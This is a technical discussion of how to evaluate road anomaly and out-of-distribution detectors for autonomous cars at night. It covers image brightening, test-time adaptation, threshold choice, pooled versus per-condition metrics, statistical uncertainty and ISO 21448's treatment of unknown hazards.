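Newer datasets include more night images, but their published scores rarely isolate the effect of darkness. The ComsAmy benchmark has 250 web photographs taken in clear weather and 218 in adverse conditions, including night. Xia and colleagues report that the AP of RPL, a detector trained with example outliers, fell from 65.4% in clear weather to 49.7% in adverse conditions, while its FPR95 rose from 43.6% to 61.4%.

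Night doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop in detector performance. On average, RPL and Mask2Anomaly held up fairly well at night and in frost and fog, and did worst in sandstorms, blizzards and rain. This is encouraging, but the test has only 218 images across six conditions, or about 36 each. People also tend to upload night photographs in which the strange object is visible, so the test probably lacks distant, unlit objects, such as a sofa 60 metres away.

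The generated images of ClimaOoD show an even smaller effect. Liu and colleagues compare clear with adverse conditions in six kinds of place, but they pool the adverse conditions, so night has no separate score. They write that AP falls by 3 to 5 points in tunnels and at night, but in their table no detector loses more than 2 points in any place.

Place matters much more than weather in that table. In clear weather, RPL's AP is 69.5% in tunnels and 87.2% in car parks. All four detectors do worst in tunnels, which may be due to the dim light, but the tunnel scenes may also contain harder objects. The weather effect may be small because the detectors are robust, or because the image generator produces nights in which everything is still easy to see. Selecting test images with clear labels would make the second explanation more likely.

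ISSU is better suited to the question because it has real images in both normal and low light. Its training set also includes low-light images, so researchers can test a model on night scenes after training it on similar ones. Laskar and colleagues report that current methods struggle with the dataset's difficult conditions, which include changes in lighting. But they list new domains and small and large objects, not darkness, as the areas where detectors most need to improve. The September 2026 comparison on ISSU by Delić and colleagues combines all lighting conditions, so it doesn't show how the newest detectors perform at night.

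Low light also occurs during the day. In 2018, Varma and colleagues showed that heavy daytime shadows on Indian roads, like low light, could badly degrade the output of models trained on Cityscapes. A test that sorts images only by time of day would count these shadows as normal conditions.

### Does brightening the image help?

One possible remedy for darkness is to brighten each image before the model processes it. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (Eje, Kolade and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with four object detectors. The "anomalies" in the title are potholes and speed bumps. The detectors trained on both, so the study measures how well a model finds known road defects in the dark, not how well it notices unknown objects.

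The darkness was synthetic. Eje and colleagues took ordinary photographs with pixel values $I$ between 0 and 1 and darkened them with

$$I' = I^{\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that is stronger in brighter pixels. They used $\gamma = 1.6$ for dusk and $\gamma = 2.8$ for night. At the night setting, a medium grey of 0.5 becomes 0.14, while a bright 0.9 becomes 0.74. A third, darker setting also adds motion blur. None of the settings adds headlight beams or the glare of oncoming cars.

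To brighten the images, they used a small network called SCI, which estimates the illumination $L$ at each pixel and divides by it:

$$R = \text{clip}\left(\frac{I'}{L},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 50%.

| Detector | Dusk, as it is | Dusk, brightened | Night, as it is | Night, brightened |
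|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 0.861 | 0.722 | 0.612 | 0.679 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.867 | 0.706 | 0.570 | 0.601 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.855 | 0.713 | 0.590 | 0.582 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.755 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.442 |

Brightening lowered all four detectors' scores by 16% to 31% at dusk. At night it helped two, made little difference to one and clearly hurt the fourth.

The gains may be limited because the division in the formula for $R$ amplifies noise along with the signal. Suppose a dark pixel has a value of 0.05 with noise of 0.02, and the network estimates an illumination of 0.1. After the division, the value is 0.5 and the noise is 0.2. The pixel is ten times brighter, but the noise is still 40% of the signal. Where a pixel is brighter than the estimated illumination, the result would exceed 1, so clipping turns it white and removes detail. This may partly explain the losses at dusk, when many areas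 are already bright enough.

Eje and colleagues then used the brightness of each image to decide how strongly to brighten it, if at all. On the validation images, this recovered most of the loss at dusk, but all four detectors still did slightly worse there than with no brightening. At night, all four did worse on these images than when SCI brightened every image in the same way. On separate test images, the method raised RT-DETR's night score by 0.071 compared with no brightening.

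The method used to darken the images also affects the scores greatly. In an early trial with a simpler method, YOLOv8n scored 0.056 at "dusk", compared with 0.855 in the final version. A low score on synthetic night images can therefore result from how the images were made, and Eje and colleagues name real night recordings as a next step.

Brightening a night image can also turn faint noise into visible texture, which an OOD detector may flag as unfamiliar. A simple check is to run the detector on images of empty night roads with and without brightening and compare the false positive rates.

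### Adapting the model while it drives

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to current conditions without using labels, and leaves the image unchanged. Many networks normalise the features in each layer by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. If darkness shifts the features, these values no longer fit, so one form of test-time adaptation computes new ones from the current image.

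Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 in the daytime training data, but on a dark street it is 4 on the road and 8 on a sofa. Subtracting the training mean gives −6 for the road and −2 for the sofa, so the road looks more unusual. If the sofa fills 5% of the image and the road fills the rest, the image's own mean is 4.2. Subtracting that instead gives −0.2 for the road and 3.8 for the sofa, so the sofa stands out, as it should. But if the sofa is close enough to fill half the image, it raises the mean to 6. The road is then at −2 and the sofa at 2, so they look equally unusual.

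Another form of adaptation, entropy minimisation, updates the network so that its predictions become more confident. This can help with a dim car that the model half recognises, but it also makes the model more confident about the sofa. If a sofa pixel has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three known classes, its entropy is 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. An update that changes them to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 lowers the entropy to 0.35. If the detector raises an alarm when entropy is above 0.7, this update removes a correct alarm.

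Gao and colleagues measured both the problem and these remedies in 2023. They took the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static, the set with pasted objects, and added random smog, colour shifts and blur. The results, in percent, are:

| Detector | AP, original | AP, corrupted | FPR95, original | FPR95, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 19.1 | 10.5 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Entropy with outlier training | 72.9 | 52.3 | 13.6 | 100.0 |
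| Pebal | 92.1 | 57.0 | 1.5 | 97.2 |
| Pebal with the image's own statistics | 86.5 | 82.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Pebal with entropy minimisation | 82.4 | 81.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Pebal with ATTA | 93.6 | 87.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Without adaptation, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unknown pixels in the corrupted images also flags nearly all the other pixels. Gao and colleagues explain that the detectors mistake the change in appearance for unknown objects. Both ordinary forms of adaptation prevent most of this damage, but they lower Pebal's AP on the original images by 6 to 10 points. A car moving between lit and unlit streets would suffer a similar loss on the lit streets, where it doesn't need the adaptation.

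ATTA, their own method, tries to adapt only as much as necessary. It compares the feature statistics of the image with those from training and turns the difference into a probability $p$ that the conditions are new. It then uses a mixture of the two means,

$$\hat{\mu} = p\,\mu_{\text{image}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{train}}$$

and mixes the variances in the same way. In a second step, it sorts the pixels into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, treats the clearest cases as known and unknown, and makes one small update to the last part of the network. The unknown group has its own class in this update, so the method doesn't force the sofa into a known class.

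This protection depends on the sofa's initial score. If a dim sofa starts in the low-scoring group, the method labels it as known, and the update may lower its score further. The adaptation is therefore most likely to mislabel the unknown objects that are already hardest to detect at night.

The figures for corrupted images also overstate ATTA's performance, because Gao and colleagues chose its settings on those same images. On the 60 real photographs of RoadAnomaly, where they kept the settings fixed, ATTA raised Pebal's AP from 45.1% to 59.1% and lowered its FPR95 from 44.6% to 33.6%. When they used only the image's own statistics instead of the mixture, the FPR95 was 57.0%, worse than with no adaptation. The photographs contain real changes in appearance, but they don't test detectors at night, and smog and blur are only partial substitutes for darkness.

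ATTA returns to the original network after every image, so one mistake can't affect the next frame. A method that keeps its updates would have more data to learn from, but it could also gradually learn to treat an unknown object as normal. At ten frames per second, a car that waits a minute behind an overturned trailer would make 600 updates with the trailer in view. To test for this, researchers would need to compare an unknown object's anomaly scores at the start and end of a night video in which it stays in view.

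## How should detection rates by day and by night be compared?

A detector that finds more unknown objects at night than by day isn't necessarily better at night. It may give every pixel a higher anomaly score in the dark, which produces more correct alarms and more false ones. Suppose that by day a detector's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for known pixels and 3 for unknown pixels, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. At night all its scores rise by 1, so the means become 1 and 4.

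Catching 95% of the unknown pixels by day requires a threshold of 1.355, which is 1.645 standard deviations below their mean score. The table shows what happens at night if the car keeps this threshold or raises it by 1.

| | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, threshold 1.355 | 95.0% | 8.8% | 98.3% |
| Night, threshold 1.355 | 99.6% | 36.1% | 98.3% |
| Night, threshold 2.355 | 95.0% | 8.8% | 98.3% |

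With the daytime threshold, the detector has a higher detection rate at night, but its false positive rate is four times as high and its AUROC is the same. Whether it seems better, worse or unchanged therefore depends on the metric. If darkness lowered the scores by 1 instead of raising them, the same threshold would catch only 74% of the unknown pixels and flag 0.9% of the known ones, again with the same AUROC.

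A new threshold restores the original rates here because the known and unknown scores shift together. Suppose instead that the mean score of known pixels rises to 1 at night while that of unknown pixels stays at 3, as might happen if the detector gives higher scores to wet, lamplit asphalt but not to a sofa. Raising the threshold to 2.355 still brings the false positive rate back to 8.8%, but the detection rate falls to 74%. Unlike in the previous case, the AUROC also changes, dropping to 92.1%.

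Both patterns occur in other fields. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) found that a machine's operating conditions mostly shifted its anomaly scores and had less effect on how well the scores separated healthy machines from faulty ones. According to *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025), on abnormal sound detection, normal and abnormal recordings are usually harder to separate after conditions change. Cameras at night probably have both problems, so a comparison should distinguish a shift in scores from a loss of separation.

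### One threshold, two thresholds or none

Using the same threshold by day and by night shows how a detector would perform if a car kept its daytime settings after dark. This is the right test for a car with only one setting, and it reveals shifts in the detector's scores between day and night.

Using separate thresholds for day and night shows how well the detector could do if the car changed the threshold at dusk. Developers have to choose both thresholds on validation drives, not on the test images.

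Threshold-free metrics such as AUROC, computed separately for day and night, measure how well the detector ranks pixels within each condition. They help show whether darkness has removed information the detector needs or only shifted its scores, but they can't be used to predict how many alarms a car would raise.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many anomalies at a preset threshold. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) reports tests on photographs of factory products, with thresholds set in advance on normal products. One detector had an average AUROC of 97.4% but caught only 70.7% of small defects. Across three random choices of the normal images used to build and calibrate it, the AUROC varied by about 0.6 percentage points, while the detection rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

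A car that switches thresholds has to estimate which condition it is in. The time of day isn't enough, because a tunnel is dark at noon and a city street may be bright at midnight. The camera's exposure and gain settings are probably a better guide, since they reflect how much light reaches the sensor. In the opening example, a car that wrongly kept the night threshold after leaving a tunnel would catch 74% of the unknown pixels instead of 95%. A test of switching should therefore use the car's estimate of the condition, mistakes included, rather than an annotator's label for the drive.

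The car also needs a threshold that suits the night. Developers can set one from ordinary night drives without any unknown objects if they aim for a certain false positive rate instead of a certain detection rate. Deng gives a rule for how many normal examples this takes. If the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent normal examples, then developers can be confident at level $1-\delta$ that the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ when

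$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta$$

For a false alarm rate of 1% and 95% confidence, $m$ must be at least 299. With 150 examples, the lowest false alarm rate that the rule can support is 1.98%.

The rule requires independent examples, so 299 frames from one night drive don't satisfy it. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) deals with this by calibrating on only the highest score from each robot run. DriveOSS has only three night drives outside its training and test sets. With the same approach, a threshold at the highest known score in those three would support only the claim that at most 63% of similar night drives contain a false alarm.

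Reweighting daytime data doesn't make up for the shortage of night images. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, but it works only if the calibration data contains such examples. If the data includes a few night images, developers could use the method to increase their weight to a realistic share.

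Some researchers reject the single threshold. *OoDDINO* (2025) argues that road scenes vary too much for one threshold and uses a network to set separate thresholds for regions that look like objects and for the rest of the image. *Robust Fault Detection* updates its threshold as the scores drift, but leaves very high scores out of the update so that a fault doesn't raise the threshold. As with adapting the model, an unknown object with only a moderately high score could still be included in the update and eventually be treated as normal.

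These methods are compatible with the one-threshold test if "fixed" refers to the whole decision rule, including how it adapts. Researchers can set the rule before the test and then run it unchanged by day and by night.

### Why pooled scores reveal little about night

Yan and colleagues pool their results over all conditions, but their counts for the DriveOSS test set show how little influence the night drives have:

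| Condition | Drives | Frames | Unknown points per frame | Share of all unknown points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | 1,766 | 502 | 76.6% |
| Cloudy | 2 | 666 | 107 | 6.2% |
| Rain | 2 | 618 | 108 | 5.8% |
| Snow | 2 | 352 | 255 | 7.8% |
| Night | 2 | 357 | 120 | 3.7% |

Night accounts for 9.5% of the frames but only 3.7% of the unknown points. A detector could miss every unknown point at night and still reach a pooled detection rate of 95% by catching 98.7% of the rest. The false positive rate at that threshold, reported as FPR95, would not show that the detector had failed at night.

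The same failure could occur on the validation set. Night drives supply 6% of its unknown points, and a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown points misses 5%. If all the missed points were from night drives, the detector would miss 83% of the unknown points at night. This is an extreme case, and a laser scanner should suffer less from darkness than a camera, but the pooled figures don't rule it out.

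Splitting the results by condition would not make average precision (AP) comparable, because unknown points are about four times as common in clear-weather frames as in night frames. Suppose each frame has 100,000 scored points, and a detector catches 90% of the unknown points and wrongly flags 1% of the known ones in both conditions. Its precision would be 31% in clear weather and 10% at night. AP averages precision over many thresholds, so it would also be lower at night, and a reader might attribute the drop to darkness when the cause was fewer chairs and boxes in the night frames.

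The clear-weather test drives have unusually many unknown points per frame. The night frames have about as many as the cloudy and rainy ones, so darkness doesn't explain the difference. In the validation set, clear-weather frames average only 109 unknown points and night frames average 77. The clear-weather test drives probably have larger or closer objects.

To compare precision by day and by night fairly, researchers can calculate it from each condition's own detection rate and false positive rate, but assume the same share of unknown points in both. Averaging this adjusted precision over the thresholds in the usual way gives an adjusted AP.

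### When the pooled ranking reverses

If two detectors run on the same images with thresholds fixed in advance, the one with the higher detection rate both by day and by night also has the higher pooled rate. This is because each detector's pooled rate is a weighted average of its day and night rates, and the weights are the same for both detectors.

AUROC and FPR95 don't have this property. When researchers pool the scores, they also compare unknown pixels from the day with known pixels from the night. The detector from the opening example has an AUROC of 98.3% in each condition. Suppose a rival separates known from unknown slightly less well, with means of 0 and 2.8, but its scores don't change at night. With equal numbers of day and night pixels, the results are:

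| | AUROC, day | AUROC, night | AUROC, pooled | FPR95, day | FPR95, night | FPR95, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting detector | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Steady detector | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.4% |

The shifting detector performs better than the steady one both by day and by night, but worse when the results are pooled. It is the better choice if the car can reliably switch thresholds between day and night; otherwise, the steady detector is better.

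Laskar and colleagues published a real case with a partial reversal in 2025. They report FPR95 on the single images of ISSU for all images together and for each lighting condition, after training on Indian roads:

| Detector | All images | Day | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 73.4% | 5.6% | 97.4% |
| PixOOD | 39.4% | 32.5% | 60.6% |
| RbA with example outliers | 3.9% | 3.4% | 74.4% |
| EAM with example outliers | 4.2% | 3.6% | 14.7% |

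RbA without example outliers is far better than PixOOD on the 848 daytime images, but PixOOD looks much better in the pooled results for all 980 images. A developer who used the pooled results to choose between them for a daytime shuttle would pick the wrong one.

The 132 low-light images can have this effect because FPR95 depends on the hardest few percent of the unknown pixels. At a false positive rate of 5%, RbA detects 93.6% of all unknown pixels, compared with 50.9% for PixOOD. The further 1.4 percentage points RbA needs to reach 95% probably include many pixels from low-light images that have very low scores.

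With example outliers, the pooled result instead hides a large difference. RbA and EAM look equally good in the first column, but in low light RbA wrongly flags five times as many known pixels as EAM. Their AP in low light is almost equal, at 75.4% and 74.5%.

"Low light" in ISSU also includes rain, fog and dawn, so these figures don't isolate night. The low-light figures for another detector, UNO, are identical to EAM's on all three measures, which looks like a copying error. Laskar and colleagues computed FPR95 separately for each condition, using the test labels to set the threshold each time. The table therefore doesn't show how a detector would perform if a car kept its daytime threshold after dark.

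### Different objects on different roads

Even with well-chosen thresholds, a difference between day and night detection rates may be caused by something other than light. Night recordings usually come from fewer streets. A team that stages objects may put them closer to the car at night, for safety, or use different objects. Franchi and colleagues point out that many bad-weather datasets come from different places than the clear-weather data, so the effects of place and weather overlap. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for path planning, where a failure on a rainy dataset may be due to the rain or to a more complex road.

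Distance alone can create most of an apparent effect, as in these invented results:

| Distance to the object | Found by day | Found at night |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m | 72 of 80 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Beyond 30 m | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All objects | 82 of 100 (82%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

The detection rate is 24 percentage points lower at night than by day, but the gap is only 5 points for near objects and 10 points for distant ones. Most of the overall gap exists because distant objects, which are harder to detect, make up 60% of the night test and only 20% of the day test.

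Stratification removes this effect by comparing like with like and then averaging the differences with the same weights for day and night:

$$\Delta = \sum_s w_s\,(d_{\text{day},s} - d_{\text{night},s})$$

Here $s$ is a group, such as objects up to 30 metres away, and $w_s$ is its weight. With equal weights for near and distant objects, the difference is 7.5 points. Researchers could add groups for size, type of object and road surface, but with 50 night objects the groups soon become too small to be useful.

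Matching is an alternative when the day test is much larger. For each night object, researchers pick a daytime object of the same type, at about the same distance and on a similar road, and leave out the other daytime objects. This wastes data and controls only for recorded properties.

Pairing is the most convincing remedy because the object and the street stay the same. A team could leave a sofa in a closed street from the afternoon until after dark and drive the same route in both conditions, which would also capture real headlights and camera noise. False positive rates are easier to compare because no unknown objects are needed. Franchi and colleagues describe ACDC, a dataset of real images taken at the same locations in different conditions, including night. Their overview lists no unknown objects for ACDC, so researchers could use it to compare false positive rates but not detection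 rates.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) made a paired comparison in factory inspection, using MVTec AD 2 (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that includes photographs of the same products under several kinds of lighting. It compared each kind with regular lighting, using the same product categories for both. AUROC for underexposed images was lower than under regular lighting, by 2.6 percentage points with one version of the detector and 4.0 with another. For overexposed images, it was about 1 point higher with both versions.

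Each comparison includes only categories with images in both lighting conditions, which avoids the common error of comparing different sets of categories. The differences are still uncertain, because each category has only 15 defective and 4 to 12 normal images per lighting condition. The study also computes each score within a single lighting condition, so it can't show whether a threshold chosen in regular light would still work in dim light.

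Researchers should not match day and night objects on properties that darkness changes. If they compare only objects with the same contrast against the road, they remove the main reason night is difficult. Labelling can unintentionally have the same effect, because an annotator who can't see an unlit crate in a night image won't label it, and the test then contains only the night objects that are easy to see. Annotators can avoid this by marking staged objects from a written record of where the team put them, or from a daytime image of the same place.

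### How certain is the difference?

Suppose a detector finds 45 of 50 objects by day and 16 of 20 at night, or 90% and 80%. The Wilson interval, which Deng uses for false positive rates, gives a range of plausible values for each rate. For a measured rate $p$ from $n$ independent objects, it runs over

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

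with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The interval is 79% to 96% by day and 58% to 92% at night.

It is better to compare the day and night rates by computing an interval for the difference between them. Their separate intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically clear. Combining the two Wilson intervals in a standard way gives a range from 6 points better at night to 32 points worse, so the test is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference between detection rates of 90% and 80%, researchers would need about 200 objects in each condition.

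Pairing narrows the margin of error a little here too. In the invented test of 200 scenes, each rendered at noon and at midnight, the detector found 50 objects only at noon and 10 only at midnight, so its detection rate was 20 points higher at noon. The margin of error on that difference is about 7.1 points on either side, compared with about 8.3 if the two sets of scenes had been unrelated. Pairing narrows the margin more when the detector's successes and failures agree more closely between the two conditions.

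All these formulas assume independent results, which the frames of one drive don't provide. If each drive has $m$ frames and the results of two frames from the same drive have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. The night test data in DriveOSS consist of 357 frames from two drives. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 19 independent frames, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 4. An interval computed from 357 supposedly independent frames would be far too narrow.

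Resampling by drive, a form of the bootstrap, avoids having to guess the correlation. For a test with 20 night drives, it works like this:

1. Draw 20 drives at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and keep all the frames of each drive drawn.
2. Compute the detection rate, or any other score, on this new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

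Deng applies the same principle to images. The study has 1,080 results, but they come from 120 images, each tested with three detectors and three random splits, so Deng resamples the images. For road tests, the resampling unit may have to be larger than a drive. If a team used the same six objects on the same street all evening, the whole evening is one unit.

Resampling drives doesn't give a reliable confidence interval when there are only two. Suppose the detector finds 90% of the unknown points in one night drive and 50% in the other, and both drives have the same number of unknown points. Each resample contains the first drive twice, the second twice, or each once, so its detection rate is 90%, 50% or 70%. The resulting "95% interval" runs from 50% to 90%, but the rates from two random night drives have only a one in two chance of falling on either side of the median rate for all night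 drives. At least six drives are needed for the range from the lowest rate to the highest to contain the median with 95% confidence.

The night drives in DriveOSS can therefore show that a detector fails, but not how often. ISSU's video set is better for estimating that rate, since its 270 low-light frames probably come from about 24 clips, judging by the average number of labelled frames per clip. But it would test detectors in low light generally, including in rain and fog.

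### A reporting protocol for day and night

A day-night comparison could follow six steps:

1. Before the test, define the conditions by something measurable, such as the light level, and separate lit streets from unlit ones and dry nights from wet ones. Fix the thresholds, or the rule that adapts them, on separate drives.
2. For each condition, publish the number of drives, objects and frames and the share of unknown pixels or points.
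3. Report the detection rate and the false positive rate at one threshold for all conditions. If the car can switch thresholds, report both rates with switching as well. Add the AUROC within each condition.
4. Compare day and night on paired objects where possible, and otherwise by distance, size, type of object and road.
5. Resample by drive and give an interval for the difference. With fewer than six drives in a condition, list the result of each drive instead.
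6. Only then combine the conditions, weighting each by how much the car will drive in it.

Weighting matters because the mix of conditions in a test set rarely matches the mix on the road. Suppose a detector catches 60% of unknown points at night and 95% in all other conditions. Its overall detection rate would be 93.7% with the mix of conditions in the DriveOSS test set, but 88% when weighted by hours for a fleet that does a fifth of its driving at night. Hours are the right weights for false alarms, which occur on every road. For missed objects, the weights should reflect how many unknown objects the car meets in each condition. If the car met twice as many per hour at night, perhaps because more animals are about, the overall rate would be 83%. Few developers will know how many unknown objects their cars meet, so hours are a reasonable substitute as long as the separate rates appear beside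 the average.

No published guideline seems to cover all of these steps for road detectors, though work in other fields supports several of them. Deng recommends reporting results at a stated threshold alongside AUROC, and resamples by independent unit. *Reproducing INP-Former* keeps the same categories on both sides of each comparison. The main disagreement is over the single threshold in step 3, which *Robust Fault Detection* calls impractical when scores shift between conditions. That is a good reason to build a car that switches thresholds, but the single-threshold result is still needed to show what happens when the switch fails.

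For DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues already give counts for each condition and fixed their thresholds on separate drives. They could also publish scores for each of the 16 test drives without recording anything new.

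## What can a test say about objects nobody thought of?

Every object in a test set is there because someone placed it, searched for it, or noticed it in a recording and labelled it. A team that puts a sofa on a test road, for example, has already thought of sofas. A test therefore samples objects that people can name as possible unknowns. Cars will also meet unknown unknowns, hazards that neither the designers nor the testers had thought of, and no score directly measures how a detector handles those.

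A detector compares its input with the training data and needs no list of strange objects, so it may well flag something nobody foresaw. It is hard to know how often it would, but this gap in the evidence does not necessarily mean the detector misses such objects.

An object can be unknown to the model, to the developers or to the testers:

| Object | Model | Developers | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|
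| Sofa in a public test set | Unknown | Known | Known |
| Object in a secret test | Unknown | Unknown, unless they guess it | Known |
| Object that developers tried only on a private track | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
| Unforeseen object that appears in web images used for pretraining | Perhaps known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unforeseen object that appears in no training data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

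Only the last two rows are unknown unknowns. Papers sometimes merge these meanings. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives samples outside the training distribution as an example of "unsafe-unknown" situations, although developers already know about some of these, such as sofas that fall off vans. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) instead treats unfamiliar input as a hazard that developers have already identified, and argues that a safety requirement should call for a detector. That reading seems better, because developers can know that something strange will turn up without knowing what it will be.

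### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses this problem. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, for example because the perception system can't interpret the car's surroundings correctly. The cause may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody wrote a rule for, or a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. According to the standard, either kind of weakness can be known or unknown at a given time.

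The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas. A scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour by the car. These examples are invented:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a sofa in daylight, which the car avoids | Area 2: a sofa on an unlit road, which the car hits in tests |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unforeseen object that the car would avoid | Area 3: an unforeseen object that the car would hit |

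*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that "known" here refers to people's prior knowledge of a scenario, not to the model's training data. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car, so the same sofa can be in area 1 for one car and area 2 for another.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises what the standard requires. For area 2, developers evaluate the risk of each scenario and change the system where necessary. For area 3, they have no scenarios to evaluate, so they must use statistics-based testing to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre. The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so one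 common scenario in area 3 can matter more than a thousand rare ones.

It is less clear how to measure progress in area 3. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) report in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that the standard lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for the size of the hazardous set or how completely a test covers the real world.

One suggested method is to vary the parameters of known scenarios to find unknown ones. Birkemeyer and colleagues give the example of a car driving at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Trying many combinations may reveal a dangerous one that nobody expected, but it will never introduce an object, such as a sofa on the road, that nobody added to the scenario. The method is still useful because many surprises involve only familiar things. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes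 a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

### If a detector misses none of 31 kinds

Suppose a detector misses a share $p$ of all the kinds of object that could appear on the road. The chance that it misses none of $n$ randomly drawn kinds is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

RoadObstacle21 has 31 kinds of object, and for $n = 31$ the bound is 9.2%. A detector that finds all 31 could therefore still miss about one kind in eleven. A single miss would raise the bound to about 14%. The formula is the same as Deng's rule for false alarms, so lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 kinds without a miss.

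Assuming that a detector misses no obstacles is generous. In the 2021 obstacle results of Chan and colleagues, road inpainting missed the fewest, but still missed 79 of the 388 labelled obstacles. An obstacle counted as missed if its adjusted IoU was 25% or less.

The bound also depends on several conditions:

- Every kind must have the same chance of being drawn, including kinds nobody has thought of.
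- The draws must be independent. An office chair, a folding chair and a wooden chair are worth less than three separate kinds.
- One trial must settle whether the detector misses a kind, although it may find a mattress standing on edge and miss one lying flat.
- The developers must have fixed the detector and its threshold beforehand, with an acceptable false positive rate. A detector that flags everything misses nothing.

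Even then, the bound applies to the share of kinds the detector misses, not the share of encounters. If the missed kinds include a common one, such as cardboard boxes, they may make up far more than 9% of the unusual objects on real roads. Drawing 31 random encounters instead of 31 random kinds would give a bound on the share of encounters missed.

An example validation target from ISO is no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a set number of hours. If hazardous events occur independently and at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of driving without one. Nobody has to list objects in advance, because the car encounters them as it drives, but the result applies only to the roads and conditions in the run.

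### How often will the next object be a new kind?

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds that have appeared only once to estimate how often new ones will appear. Suppose a fleet of cars records 400 chance encounters with unusual objects, and 30 of these are with kinds that occur only once in the record. The estimated chance that the next encounter is with a new kind is

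$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{30}{400} = 7.5\%$$

where $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $N$ is the number of encounters.

We can see why this works by removing one encounter from the record and checking whether its kind appears among the other 399. If it doesn't, that encounter would have surprised someone who had only the rest of the record. Repeating this for every encounter gives 30 surprises in 400.

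The estimate is uncertain. If another 10 kinds appeared exactly twice, an approximate 95% interval would run from about 4% to 11%. The encounters must also be independent and come from the same mix of objects as future ones, so a record from one city in summer may not give a useful estimate for a mountain road in winter.

The result also depends on what counts as a kind. Published counts of the kinds of object in LostAndFound range from 9 to 42. If the fleet's annotators merged several sorts of chair and 10 of the 30 single sightings disappeared, the estimate would fall to 5% even though the objects on the road were the same. The annotators need to settle on the categories before they count.

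The upper bound applies to how many kinds of object the detector misses, while the Good-Turing estimate is the chance that the next unusual object is of a new kind, whether or not the detector flags it. If a car meets an unusual object every 1,000 km on average, a 7.5% chance means it will at first meet a new kind about every 13,000 km.

### Why hand-picked objects break both estimates

Suppose 1,000 kinds of object could appear on the road, and a research team could think of 400 of them and obtain examples. The detector finds all 400 but misses half of the other 600. It will get a perfect score on any 31 kinds the team chooses, which gives an upper bound of 9.2% on the share of kinds it misses, but the true share is 30%. Testing all 400 would lower the bound to 0.7%, though the detector would still miss 30% of all kinds.

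The Good-Turing estimate fails differently, because it depends on how many times the team films each object rather than on what appears on the road. If the team films each of 31 objects once, every kind has been seen exactly once and the estimate is 100%. If it films each object twice, no kind has been seen exactly once and the estimate is 0%.

Staged objects also have to be portable, cheap, and safe to leave on a road for a few minutes. A sagging power cable or a burning tyre meets few of these conditions. Yan and colleagues describe the objects in DriveOSS as plausible in driving environments, which is a sensible rule for a benchmark but excludes implausible objects. If the labels showed which objects the team had placed and which it had come across by chance, others could at least analyse the second group separately.

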